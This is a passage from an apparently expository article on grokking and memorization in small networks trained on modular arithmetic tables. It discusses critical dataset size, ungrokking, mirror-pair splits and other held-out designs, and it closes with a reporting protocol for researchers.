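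The third test is whether learning carries over from one cell to another. Researchers usually check this with held-out sums, but there are none when every cell is in the training data. They can instead teach the finished network something new. Suppose they add an eighth symbol, X, that behaves exactly like 5, and train only X's own weights on the single example 1 + X = 6. In the circle network, a step of 1 reaches 6 only from the position of 5, so X has to take that position to fit the example. The network then gets the other 14 new cells right without further training, including X + 4 = 2 and X + X = 3. The storage network would have to learn all 15 separately.

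This test resembles Evans's example of a new name, which a speaker hears in one sentence and then understands in ten. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the training method might not find the right place for X even in a network that adds.

The last test is whether the amount a mechanism must store grows more slowly than the number of cells. Evans's language needs 100 axioms as a list and 21 as a theory. With 100 names and 100 predicates, the list would need 10,000 axioms and the theory 201. A stored addition table needs p² entries, while the circle procedure needs two coordinates for each number on each circle. For p = 7 with three circles, the procedure needs 42 coordinates, nearly as many as the table's 49 entries. For p = 113 with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, it needs 1,130 coordinates, compared with 12,769 entries in the table.

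A network stores fewer numbers than the list only if it uses few circles. There are 56 distinct circles for p = 113, and a network that used them all would store 12,656 coordinates, about as many numbers as the list. The test also requires networks trained on different primes, since a single network can't show a rate of growth. Researchers who write proofs about these networks similarly compare the length of the proof with the work of checking every input.

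### Is looking up an answer an algorithm too?

Looking up an answer in a stored table is itself a computation. The storage network runs all 98 neurons on every input and goes through the same steps whichever sum it receives. The parts that matter for the first test therefore can't include the retrieval steps, because every cell of any table shares them.

One way to tell retrieval from calculation is to ask what else the same steps could produce. The storage network could hold any of the roughly 10⁴¹ possible 7 by 7 tables if only its output weights changed. The circle network can produce far fewer. Suppose a researcher may move each number and each answer to any of the seven places on the circles, even putting two in the same place. There are 7⁷ ways to arrange the numbers and 7⁷ ways to arrange the answers, so the network can produce at most 7¹⁴ tables, or about 7 × 10¹¹, which is fewer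 than one in 10²⁹ of the total. Its steps do the adding, so changing what it stores about each number can't make it hold an arbitrary table.

Another objection is that real procedures contain tables, as Levesque's Book B and the circle procedure both do. What varies is how many sums use each entry. Here are four ways to get the 7 by 7 table right:

| Mechanism | Entries | Sums that use each entry |
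|---|---|---|
| Store every cell | 49 | 1 |
| Store one answer for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 together, and so on | 28 | 1 or 2 |
| Add as ordinary numbers, then look up the remainder of the total (0 to 12) | 13 | 1 to 7 |
| Store a position on the circles for each number | 7 | 13 |

The first mechanism is clearly a stored table and the last an algorithm. The one with 28 entries is also a stored table, but it uses the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't matter in addition. The one with 13 entries calculates part of the answer and looks up the rest. A network could also calculate most sums and store a few exceptions. No number of entries separates tables from algorithms, so the difference is one of degree.

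Some philosophers would say there is no difference, because any system computes anything if we can match its states to a program's states however we like. Hilary Putnam argued for a version of this in *Representation and Reality* (1988). John Searle wrote in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

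A researcher could use this trick on the storage network by labelling each pair of neurons with the angle that the circle procedure reaches on that cell, such as 102.9 degrees for 5 + 4. The network would then appear to add angles. But the researcher did the 49 additions while writing the labels, and the list of labels is as long as the table it explains. The description also makes false predictions. If the network combined two positions, it would have an intermediate step whose partial loss made it confuse 5 + 4 with 5 − 4, along with 41 other such pairs. The storage network has no such step. We can rule out labels of this kind by requiring a description to be much shorter than the table and to predict the effects of damage.

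A researcher can alter any part of a network, run all the inputs again and record which answers change and how. The result depends on what they count as a part, such as a single weight, a neuron or a whole frequency, so they have to say which. Once they have, the result is a fact about the network, and it covers every effect of the alteration on the answers because the domain is finite and every input has been tested. Whether to call the mechanism with 28 entries a table is a choice of words, but a researcher can check that deleting the entry shared by 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 removes both answers and leaves the other 47 unchanged.

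## How much does the size of the held-out set decide the verdict?

The four tests in the last section require access to a network's weights. Most experiments start with a simpler measurement, the network's score on held-out cells. Researchers usually report that the network generalized if this score is high, and that it memorized if it gets only the training cells right. The same table and the same kind of network can give either result, depending on how many cells the experimenter holds out and how long training lasts.

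In *Exploring Grokking*, a small study, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) trained networks on different fractions of the addition table modulo 97. With 15 percent of the table in training, their transformer answered almost none of the held-out sums correctly after 25,000 epochs. With 30 percent, it fit the training sums after about 200 steps and answered all the held-out sums correctly after about 9,100. In a second set of runs, which used the original code of Power and colleagues and encoded the sums differently, held-out accuracy stayed low until the training set reached about 40 percent of the table. At 75 and 90 percent, it rose almost as fast as training accuracy.

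Power and colleagues drew the first such curves in 2022. On the table for shuffles of five objects, they measured how many steps a network needed to get 99 percent of the held-out cells right. When the training set was around 25 to 30 percent of the table, shrinking it by one percentage point of the table raised the number of steps by 40 to 50 percent. Shrinking it by five points would therefore multiply the steps by between five and eight. The network still fit the training cells in 1,000 to 10,000 steps. They stopped most of their other runs at 100,000 steps, so a network that needed longer counted as a failure.

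Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, gave names to the possible outcomes:

| Phase | Over 90% of training cells right | Over 90% of held-out cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Within 100,000 steps | Less than 1,000 steps after the training cells |
| Grokking | Within 100,000 steps | Later than that, but within 100,000 steps |
| Memorization | Within 100,000 steps | Not within 100,000 steps |
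| Confusion | Not within 100,000 steps | Not within 100,000 steps |

Every row depends on the number of training steps. By these criteria, the division run that made grokking famous would count as memorization, because its held-out accuracy had barely begun to rise at step 100,000.

Liu and colleagues also explained why a network needs some minimum amount of data. Suppose a network adds together the learned positions of two numbers and reads the answer off the total. The task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 5, and the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, which both make 4, and 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, which both make 6. If each answer has its own total, then

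position(0) + position(4) = position(1) + position(3)

position(1) + position(5) = position(2) + position(4)

Adding the two equations and cancelling the shared terms leaves position(0) + position(5) = position(2) + position(3). So if 0 + 5 is also in the training set, the network will get 2 + 3 right without having trained on it. With enough equations, the positions must form an evenly spaced row, and the network gets every sum right. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set usually contains enough equations once it covers about 40 percent of the 55 different sums. Their trained networks changed behaviour at about the same point.

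### What it costs to memorize

That explains why too few training cells leave the held-out answers undetermined, but not why a network that has already memorized its training cells would change to something else. Nanda and colleagues speculated in an appendix that this happens because memorizing gets more complex as the training set grows, while a general solution stays the same size. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory with predictions.

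Once a network gets every training cell right, it can still reduce its loss by increasing the right answer's lead over the others. That takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. If two mechanisms, or circuits, in the network both fit the training cells, training therefore strengthens the one that gets a bigger lead from the same amount of weight, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

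The two hand-built networks of Morwani and colleagues make it possible to work out an example for p = 113. Let the cost of a network be the sum of its squared weights, which is what weight decay pushes down, and require the right answer to lead by 1 on every training cell. With the weights balanced to make the cost as low as possible, each pair of neurons in the storage network costs about 2.4, so storing D cells, at one pair per cell, costs about 2.4 × D. The network that adds on all 56 circles costs about 2,050 for the same lead. That figure doesn't depend on D, because the same 448 neurons serve every cell. In the graph, the stars show the cost of storing and the double line the cost of adding:

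```
  Cost
 4,500 |                                     *
 4,000 |                                 *
 3,500 |                            *
 3,000 |                        *
 2,500 |                    *
 2,000 |================X=======================
 1,500 |            *
 1,000 |       *
   500 |   *
       +---------+---------+---------+---------+
       0        500      1,000     1,500     2,000
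                  Cells in the training set
```

The lines cross at about 860 cells, or 7 percent of the table. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours storing the table below this size and adding above it. With the roughly 3,800 training cells that Nanda and colleagues used, the weight-decay penalty for storing would be more than four times the penalty for adding. The figure of 860 applies to these two constructions, and a trained transformer may store or add with a smaller penalty.

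Varma and colleagues therefore measured the two lines in transformers trained on the p = 113 table. To get networks that could only memorize, they gave the training cells random answers. As the number of cells grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores. To get networks that only generalized, they trained on large parts of the real table and kept the runs in which over 95 percent of the size of the scores came from the cosine waves of the circle procedure. The weight these networks needed didn't change with the number of cells. Both measurements varied a good deal between random starting points.

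For a delay to appear, the general circuit must not only be more efficient but also form more slowly, so that the network memorizes first. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which both circuits were lookup tables. One table was right on every cell, and the other was right only on the training cells. When the fully correct table needed less weight and gained strength more slowly, the simulation produced a grokking curve. When it needed more weight, held-out performance never improved, and when the two gained strength equally fast, the delay vanished. A grokking curve therefore doesn't prove that a network learned an algorithm, since this simulation produced one using only lookup tables.

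They also note that, under their theory, if the table is small enough, even training on all of its cells may not make the general circuit the more efficient one.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the critical size is real, a network that already generalizes should stop doing so when its training set shrinks below that size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full p = 113 table, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 cells, with ten random starting points for each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other cells fell almost to zero, while the networks still got every cell in the subset right. On subsets of about 800 to 1,000 cells, some runs settled at around 70 percent. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which accuracy dropped. The theory predicts this, because weight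 decay of any strength favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same output.

These networks had once answered all 12,769 sums correctly. Further training on a smaller set of the same sums, still with correct answers, made them forget most of the table.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, using 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 cells. At least six runs ended in what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to partial held-out accuracy, such as 83 percent. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized completely. One run on 1,532 cells, or 12 percent of the table, reached about 55 percent at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs before generalizing completely.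 Varma and colleagues guess that with more time, many of the runs that generalized partially would have generalized completely, and many of those that failed would have generalized partially.

Varma and colleagues also acknowledge two weaknesses. A network that started from the full solution kept 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 cells, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. The critical size therefore depends on which circuits training produces, and they call it an "oversimplified concept". The theory also relies on weight decay, although other researchers have seen grokking without it. They suspect that training has a similar but weaker tendency to favour efficient circuits even without it.

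### Is there a fixed threshold?

Later work has confirmed the general pattern, but the critical size depends on the network as well as the table. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reproduced semi-grokking with networks of different widths, averaging 11 random starts for each setting. A network of width 64 semi-grokked on 2,000 to 3,000 examples and had a critical size of about 3,000, while a network of width 32 needed about 4,000 to do as well. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks trained on less data than the critical size only memorized. At the critical size, they took about 3,500 steps to generalize, and with more data they took as few as 500.

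Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, dispute the role of weight size in generalization. They used distillation, in which one network (the student) trains partly on the output scores of another (the teacher). The teacher had learned addition modulo 113 from 35 percent of the table. The student then learned addition modulo 107 from only 20 percent, with or without weight decay, and its weights grew as it generalized. This shows that a network can generalize without its weights shrinking, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the teacher's scores contain more information than the answers alone.

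Without a teacher, Singh and colleagues' networks never generalized from 25 percent of the table or less, and they conclude that generalization is impossible below this threshold. But they trained for at most 30,000 epochs. In the experiments of Varma and colleagues, a network trained on 12 percent of the table generalized after 18 million epochs, about 600 times as long. The failures at 20 and 25 percent therefore don't show whether those networks would have generalized with more training.

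The fraction at which the delay disappears also varies between studies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20 percent of the addition table modulo 97, on the grounds that networks generalize without the delay when the fraction is larger. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the delay with 50 percent of the same table.

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) define the critical size as the smallest training set they tried on which at least one run reached a chosen accuracy within 50,000 updates, so it depends on training time. They also found that more data doesn't always help. Their transformers generalized fastest with a training set of intermediate size on a task that involves filling in a table of scores for matching two short DNA sequences. On three-digit multiplication, extra data sped up learning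 at first and then made little difference.

### Does the order of the data matter?

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, reports generalization from a far smaller fraction. The task is addition modulo 9,973, whose table has about 100 million cells. LeDoux trained on 300,000 of them, or 0.3 percent, and tested on a million others. Four networks had the same starting weights and training cells, and only the order of the cells differed:

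| Order of the training cells | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| First number rising in steps of 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Random order, same order every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| New random order every epoch (the usual method) | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | 0.01%, the level of guessing, after 5,000 epochs |

With the same training cells and the same test, the verdict was "generalized" for two runs and "memorized" for the one that used the usual method. The network that trained on cells sorted by answer didn't even memorize its training cells.

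A low training fraction is no reason to disbelieve the result. Each number still appears in about 60 training sums here, compared with about 68 in the 30 percent split that Nanda and colleagues used for p = 113. The crossing point in the comparison above also falls as the modulus grows, to about 0.3 percent of the table at p = 9,973.

The result also calls for caution because it comes from a single study of one task by one independent researcher. LeDoux trained with each of the two fixed orders from six random starts, and 11 of the 12 runs generalized. LeDoux ran the usual method only once and stopped it at 5,000 epochs, so it might have generalized later. A fixed order also keeps the same cells together in each small training batch, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On the much smaller table modulo 97, with 26.5 percent in training, the usual method generalized too, and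 the random fixed order needed 9 to 32 percent fewer epochs, depending on weight decay. This evidence suggests that order has a modest effect on how fast a network generalizes on tables of the size most grokking research uses.

### When almost the whole table is in training

When only a few cells are held out, a network can in principle get them right without knowing how to add. Every answer appears exactly once in each row and column of a modular addition table (a Latin square), so a network that had learned only this rule could fill in the missing cells by elimination.

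In the addition table modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2. If that is the only cell missing from row 5, the row contains every answer except 2, so the answer must be 2. If 5 + 1 = 6 is missing too, row 5 lacks both 2 and 6, but column 4 still contains a 6, at 2 + 4, which rules out 6. Row 5 and column 4 leave both answers possible only if 2 + 4 is also missing.

A wrong answer therefore survives only if the experimenter has held out two particular cells, the one where it appears in the row and the one where it appears in the column. If a share h of the cells is held out at random, the chance of that is h × h. The table has p − 1 wrong answers, and elimination has to rule out all of them, so the chance that it fixes a given held-out cell is

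(1 − h²)^(p − 1)

For p = 113, this gives:

| Share held out | Number of held-out cells | Chance that elimination fixes a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 128 | 99% |
| 5% | 638 | 76% |
| 10% | 1,277 | 32% |
| 20% | 2,554 | 1% |
| 30% | 3,831 | 0.003% |

These figures count only the cells that the training cells determine directly. Filling those in and repeating the process, as in a Sudoku, could often determine more. The method works on any Latin square, including one not generated by a formula.

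This arithmetic shows that a high score doesn't rule out filling in cells by elimination, not that networks do so. But a network that scores 99 percent with 1 percent of the table held out has done no better than someone who knows the rule about rows and columns but can't add. The test also has only 128 cells, so one mistake changes the score by 0.8 percentage points, and a method that fails on one unseen cell in a hundred would still get a perfect score more than a quarter of the time.

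With 70 percent held out, as in the experiment of Nanda and colleagues, direct elimination determines almost none of the missing cells, so a high score is much stronger evidence of a rule that covers the whole table. A low score, however, may only mean that training stopped too early. Saying that a network generalized or memorized therefore means little without the training fraction and the number of steps. The meaning of a score also depends a good deal on which cells are missing. In a random split of the table modulo 61 in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), about a third of the 2,494 held-out sums were in the training set with their two numbers swapped.

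## Can the choice of held-out pairs reverse the verdict?

Two sums that differ only in order, such as 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, are a mirror pair. A random split often puts one of them in the training set and the other in the held-out set. A network that treats both orders alike then gets the held-out sum right just by remembering the training one.

Some networks treat both orders alike by design. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains several multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of neuron layers without a transformer's attention. These MLPs first add the embeddings of the two numbers, so 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 are the same input. An MLP that had only memorized the study's 1,882 training sums would therefore also get about 1,490 of the 7,527 held-out ones right, or 20 percent.

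The share of held-out sums with a mirror in the training set is generally about equal to the training fraction. A stored table that ignores order therefore scores about 30 percent on held-out sums when trained on 30 percent of the table, and about 80 percent when trained on 80 percent. The semi-grokking run of Varma and colleagues that stayed at 55 percent was trained on only 12 percent of the table, so mirrors can't explain most of its score.

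Researchers can overlook mirrored pairs even when they are trying to rule out memorization. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses a "disjoint-pair" split to keep a network from memorizing pairs. It shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs modulo 97 and trains on half. No ordered pair appears in both halves, but about half of the held-out sums a + b have their mirror, b + a, in training.

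*Assign and Add* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a model that reads sums in several written forms, such as "c = 1, c + 3". It leaves some sums out of training in every form, and the model still gets them right if it trains on at least a quarter of the 59 by 59 table. The model can't have copied the answer to 1 + 3 from another way of writing that sum. But unless 3 + 1 is left out too, the model could still get the answer from there, because both orders give the same result.

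### Same size, opposite results

The obvious remedy is a mirrored split, which keeps both members of every mirror pair on the same side. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars, Kitsak and Hofstee compared it with a random split on addition modulo 97. Both splits had 4,705 training and 4,704 held-out sums. They trained a two-layer transformer like that of Power and colleagues for 150,000 epochs without weight decay.

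The network grokked with the random split, but with the mirrored split it fit the training sums while its held-out accuracy stayed low. Tian and colleagues repeated the mirrored experiment ten times with different random starts and mirrored splits, and got the same result. By the usual standard, the network learned the rule with the random split and memorized the training sums with the mirrored one.

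The two training sets have the same number of cells but cover different numbers of distinct sums. The table modulo 97 has 4,656 mirror pairs and 97 doubles (sums such as 5 + 5), so it has 4,753 distinct sums. A random half split holds out both members of a mirror pair a quarter of the time, so the training set covers three quarters of the mirror pairs and half of the doubles, or about 3,540 distinct sums. In the mirrored split, the second member of each pair adds no new sum, so the same number of cells covers only about 2,377.

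Tian and colleagues also tried splits in between, which keep only some of the mirror pairs together, and random splits of other sizes. This table puts their results in order of the expected number of distinct sums:

| Training set | Cells | Distinct sums | Did the network grok? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the table, all mirror pairs together | 4,705 | 2,377 | No |
| Random 40% of the table | 3,764 | 3,019 | Not completely |
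| Half the table, 70% of mirror pairs together | 4,705 | 3,075 | Not completely |
| Random 45% of the table | 4,234 | 3,291 | Yes |
| Half the table, 60% of mirror pairs together | 4,705 | 3,308 | Yes |
| Random half of the table | 4,705 | 3,540 | Yes |

A critical dataset size makes more sense measured in distinct sums than in cells. In one case 4,234 cells were enough and in another 4,705 were too few, but the number of distinct sums does predict the outcome, with the change somewhere between 3,075 and 3,300. (Tian and colleagues' count for the 60 percent split is a little lower, about 3,230.) In their main text they describe grokking as gradually returning when the share of pairs kept together falls toward 70 percent, but their appendix reports the first clear case at 60. They mention ten runs only for the fully mirrored split, so repeating the other splits might move the boundary.

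The boundary also applies only to this network and this training method. The 30 percent split that Nanda and colleagues used for p = 113 contains about 3,260 of the 6,441 distinct sums in that table, or 51 percent. Their network, trained with weight decay, learned to add from that split. The mirrored split of Tian and colleagues contains 50 percent of the distinct sums in a somewhat smaller table. Their failing runs therefore don't show that no network can learn from half the distinct sums, or that this network would still have failed with weight decay or more training time.

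### Warning signs in the failing runs

The failing runs still showed two signs that researchers associate with grokking. One is a series of sudden spikes in the training loss, known as slingshots. Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022 that grokking almost always starts near these spikes and doesn't happen without them. The spikes also appeared in the mirrored runs, so they don't guarantee grokking.

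The other sign is that a few Fourier frequencies dominate the weights. Some frequencies were also stronger than others in the mirrored runs, though the pattern was much weaker. Tian and colleagues call this a misleading measure of progress, because it indicated some progress while held-out accuracy showed none.

Alternatively, a faint set of frequencies might belong to a half-formed adding mechanism that the memorized answers still outweigh. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish such a network from one that has only stored its training sums. Researchers would have to test the frequencies directly, for example by ablating them.

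### Earlier signs that distinct sums matter

Power and colleagues noticed in 2022 that operations that give the same answer in either order, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less training data than similar operations that don't, such as x − y. That makes sense, because a table for a symmetric operation has only about half as many distinct facts to learn.

In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) removed the mirrored pairs by keeping only one order of each sum, then trained a small network on addition modulo 53. With half of the remaining 1,431 sums in training, held-out accuracy rose late but peaked at 85 percent, whereas the same network had grokked on a random half of the full table. With 80 percent of the sums in training, it generalized again. The number of distinct sums in training explains this too. A random half of the full table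 covers about 1,060, half of the reduced table about 716, and 80 percent of the reduced table about 1,145.

A different explanation is that networks need to see mirror pairs in training to learn that order doesn't matter. Hwang and Park (2026) propose in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that grokking networks first memorize and then pick up the symmetries of the task. They measured how much a network's outputs differ on inputs that the symmetries link. Across 20 runs per task, the runs in which this difference fell below a certain level reached perfect held-out accuracy, and the others didn't.

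Hwang and Park suggest that a network learns the symmetries from repeated examples in its training data, such as mirror pairs. But the mirrored split modulo 97 has about 2,330 complete mirror pairs in training, twice as many as the random split, and only the mirrored split failed. Seeing both orders together is therefore not enough. Knowing that order doesn't matter also doesn't help with the held-out sums in a mirrored split, because none of them has a trained mirror. Their account also includes associativity, the rule that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), which links sums that aren't mirrors. That part of their explanation could still be right.

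### Scoring the mirrors separately

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured how mirrors affect the held-out score. As part of experiments on training loss, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 61 and scored the held-out sums with a trained mirror separately from those without. With a random 33 percent of the table in training, about a third of the held-out sums had a trained mirror.

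The network learned the held-out sums with trained mirrors almost as if they were training sums. In eight of ten runs, it got 90 percent of them right within 240 to 520 updates. It took about 1,800 updates to get even 10 percent right on the held-out sums without trained mirrors. But the score on all held-out sums was already about 30 percent at around update 600, so an experimenter who looked only at that score would have thought the network was well on its way to learning the rule.

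Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also ran a mirrored split, which they call mirror-free because no held-out sum has its mirror in training. They put 55 percent of the table in training, to match the number of distinct sums in the random split. These are medians over ten runs of each, for the held-out sums without trained mirrors:

| | Random split, 33% | Mirrored split, 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Training cells | 1,227 | 2,046 |
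| Distinct sums in training | 1,021 to 1,039 | 1,038 to 1,043 |
| Updates to 10% right | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Updates to 50% right | 3,500 | 4,300 |
| Updates to 90% right | 5,400 | 7,600 |

The rise starts at nearly the same time, although the mirrored split has two thirds more training cells. It is then slower, so the number of distinct sums is a better predictor of when the network starts to generalize than of how long the rise takes. In the only run with a mirrored split at the original 33 percent, which has just 622 distinct sums, the network didn't generalize within 15,000 updates.

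A random split can make a network that stores answers look as if it is learning to add, because the held-out set contains sums the network has already seen in the other order. A mirrored split with the same training fraction can cause the opposite error. Its training set has fewer distinct sums, so a network that would learn to add can look like a memorizer.

A researcher can avoid the second error by enlarging the mirrored training set. A random split with training fraction f covers about 2f − f² of the distinct sums, so the matching mirrored split needs a training fraction of 2f − f². This is 0.55 for f = 0.33, as in the table above, and 0.75 for the half split of Tian and colleagues.

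### Numbers that the network rarely sees

Two splits can also differ in how often each number appears. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP on tables modulo 97. They tested on a random 20 percent of each table and trained on another 30 percent, chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling ignored which numbers appeared, uniform sampling spread the combinations evenly, and skewed sampling favoured some values of the first number.

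With skewed sampling, the network fit its training data but generalized poorly, even though the training set was the same size. The network usually generalized faster with uniform sampling than with random sampling, but the advantage faded as the batch size (the number of sums used for each update) reached 512.

The reason lies in how training changes an embedding. For each number, an update does this:

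new embedding = (1 − ηλ) × old embedding − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the gradient is the correction computed from the sums in the batch. If the number isn't in the batch, its gradient is zero and only the shrinking is left, though some training methods also carry over part of earlier corrections. A random batch of 64 sums leaves out any given number about 27 percent of the time, while a batch of 512 almost never does. A number that rarely appears in the training set gets few corrections but just as much shrinking as the others.

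If a number never appears in training, its embedding gets no corrections. Suppose an experimenter tests whether the network can handle a new number by holding out all 13 sums that contain a 5 in the table modulo 7. With the weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, the embedding of 5 would shrink to less than a thousandth of its starting size in 7,000 steps. In the circle network, 5 would then have coordinates close to (0, 0) instead of a place on the circle. Both identities for adding angles would give roughly 0, so all seven possible answers to 5 + 4 would get nearly the same score.

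The storage network would give all seven answers a score of 0, because it never stored that row. A network that adds and one that only looks up answers fail this test in the same way, so we can't infer the mechanism from a failure. Without weight decay, the embedding of 5 would stay at its random starting value, and the adding network would return a more or less random answer.

Holding out only the sums with 5 as the *first* number causes a different problem. A transformer that uses one embedding for both positions can learn the embedding of 5 from sums such as 4 + 5. But those sums mirror the held-out ones, so the training data already contains the answers to six of the seven sums in the row. In a network with separate weights for the two positions, like that of Morwani and colleagues, the weights for 5 as a first number remain untrained.

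Holding out every sum with a certain answer fails for a similar reason. If no training sum makes 2, training never raises the score of 2 on any input. A network's output weights turn its internal state into a score for each symbol. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) proved that if two symbols never occur as answers in training and the network fits its data well, each update with weight decay brings the two symbols' output weights closer together. These weights end up nearly the same, so the network can hardly tell the symbols apart.

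Lazić and colleagues trained a network to solve logic puzzles by applying rules such as "if A then B" to a list of facts. They kept 100 symbols out of training, and the network struggled with puzzles that used several of them. It solved these puzzles reliably after three changes: an added component for copying symbols, more varied symbols in the training data, and embeddings that were either frozen or reset at intervals. The earlier failures therefore came from how the network represented new symbols, and weren't evidence that it couldn't follow the rules.

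Those changes wouldn't be enough for addition. A puzzle contains everything the network needs to know about a new symbol, but if the network has never trained on the symbol 5, nothing in the input 5 + 4 shows that the symbol means 5 rather than 6. The network needs at least one sum that contains the symbol. The fair version of this experiment is the test with the added symbol X, which gives the network the single example 1 + X = 6.

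Holding out a square block avoids these problems. For p = 113, an experimenter could choose 34 numbers at random and hold out every sum in which both numbers come from that group. This removes 1,156 cells, or 9 percent of the table. The mirror of every held-out sum is also held out, and each of the 34 numbers still appears in 158 training sums. Filling in cells by elimination would be much harder than with a scattered 9 percent. The rule about rows and columns directly determines about 40 percent of the missing cells when they are scattered but almost none in the block, because every affected row is missing 30 percent of its cells.

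The 34 numbers shouldn't be consecutive, or elimination can fill in the block one cell at a time. For example, if the held-out block in addition modulo 7 pairs 4, 5 and 6 with each other, row 4 is missing the answers 1, 2 and 3, and column 6 is missing 3, 4 and 5. So 4 + 6 must be 3, and the other cells follow in the same way.

### How many runs are enough?

Even with a well-chosen split, a single run can give the wrong verdict. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on small arithmetic tasks and counted a run as a success if its best held-out accuracy reached 70 percent. As the training set grew, the share of successful runs jumped from almost none to almost all. On (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, the network failed in all ten runs when it trained on about 8 percent of the inputs, and this might have looked like a limit on what it could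 learn. When it trained on 40 percent, it learned the task almost perfectly.

Near the threshold, the verdict depends heavily on chance. On (a + b) × (c + d) modulo 10 with 20 percent in training, Ootani first got no successes in three runs, then three successes in ten. Changing only the number of processor threads, which affects how the computer rounds its sums, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 runs. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics card reversed 19 of 100 outcomes. The reversals went both ways, and the overall success rate didn't detectably change. Ootani is an independent researcher working alone with unusually small networks, but the results are a good reason to report success rates instead of single runs.

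### A short protocol

A paper that reports held-out accuracy on one of these tables should give:

1. The rule for the split, including whether it keeps mirror pairs together and whether the network's design treats both orders alike.
2. The number of distinct sums in training, as well as the number of cells.
3. Held-out accuracy for sums with a trained mirror and, separately, for sums without one.
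4. The smallest number of training sums in which any number appears in each position, and the smallest number for any answer.
5. The number of random starts and random splits, the share that succeeded, the accuracy that counts as success, and the number of training steps.

Before calling a network a memorizer, researchers should check that every number and answer appears in training, then repeat the experiment with more distinct sums and more training steps. If the original split was mirrored with training fraction f, they should also run a random split with the same fraction and a mirrored split with the larger fraction 2f − f². If the network succeeds on either, it can learn the rule, and its first training set was too small for that set-up.

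Before concluding that a network learned the rule, researchers should check that it also gets held-out sums right when their mirrors (b + a for a + b) were not in the training set. They should then train new networks on a mirrored split with a matching number of distinct sums, and on a split that holds out a square block of randomly chosen numbers. If accuracy is high only on sums whose mirrors were trained, the network may have stored one answer for each mirror pair.

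## How does the range of inputs change the answer?

Before choosing a split, the researcher has already chosen how big the table is, and that choice can change the verdict too.

The tables so far use bare symbols and end at p − 1. Numbers written in digits can be any length, so no training set covers every sum. Full coverage is possible only below a limit the researcher picks, such as 99. A network that stores every answer below one limit may have to compute the answers below a higher one.

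### One rule, seven table sizes

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian and colleagues kept the rule fixed and changed only the range of inputs. The rule is x^y modulo 1997, the remainder when x to the power y is divided by 1997. In the smallest table, x and y run from 0 to 96. In the largest, they run from 0 to 1996, which covers every possible remainder. Each smaller table is contained in the larger ones, with the same answers.

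For each size, they trained a two-layer transformer on a random half of the cells, using up to 121 combinations of learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and weight decay. All runs on a table started from the same weights. They sorted the runs into the four phases of Liu and colleagues, with slightly different cut-offs. A run counted as comprehension if it ended with at least 95 percent accuracy on both halves and already had half the held-out cells right when its training accuracy reached 95 percent.

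As the range grew, the runs that only memorized became rarer and then disappeared, and runs that learned the training and held-out cells together appeared and became more common. A count of storage space predicts the first of these changes. The network has about 900,000 weights, and each answer takes about 11 bits:

| Numbers up to | Training cells | Bits per weight needed to store them |
|---|---|---|
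| 96 | 4,700 | 0.06 |
| 396 | 79,000 | 0.95 |
| 796 | 318,000 | 3.8 |
| 1996 | 1,994,000 | 24 |

In the measurements quoted earlier, trained networks stored about 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight. At those rates, a network can easily store the training half of the smallest table but not that of the largest, where a run either finds something more compact or fails. Larger tables also give the network more training cells for each base x, about 48 in the smallest table and about 1,000 in the largest.

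Tian and colleagues explain the result by arguing that many settings of the weights fit the training half of a small table but fail on the held-out half, and that few such settings remain when the table is large. They can't directly measure the sets of weights that fit each half, and they call the number of runs in each phase an indirect probe.

Undertraining may explain part of the trend. Runs that fit neither half were common on the larger tables, and the largest table got about 62,000 updates, compared with 150,000 for the smallest, so some of those runs may only have needed more training. In a separate check, Tian and colleagues trained the network to fit one half and get the other wrong. This was easy on the smallest table, but on the largest the network ended with almost nothing right on either half. They concede that this may reflect a general loss of trainability.

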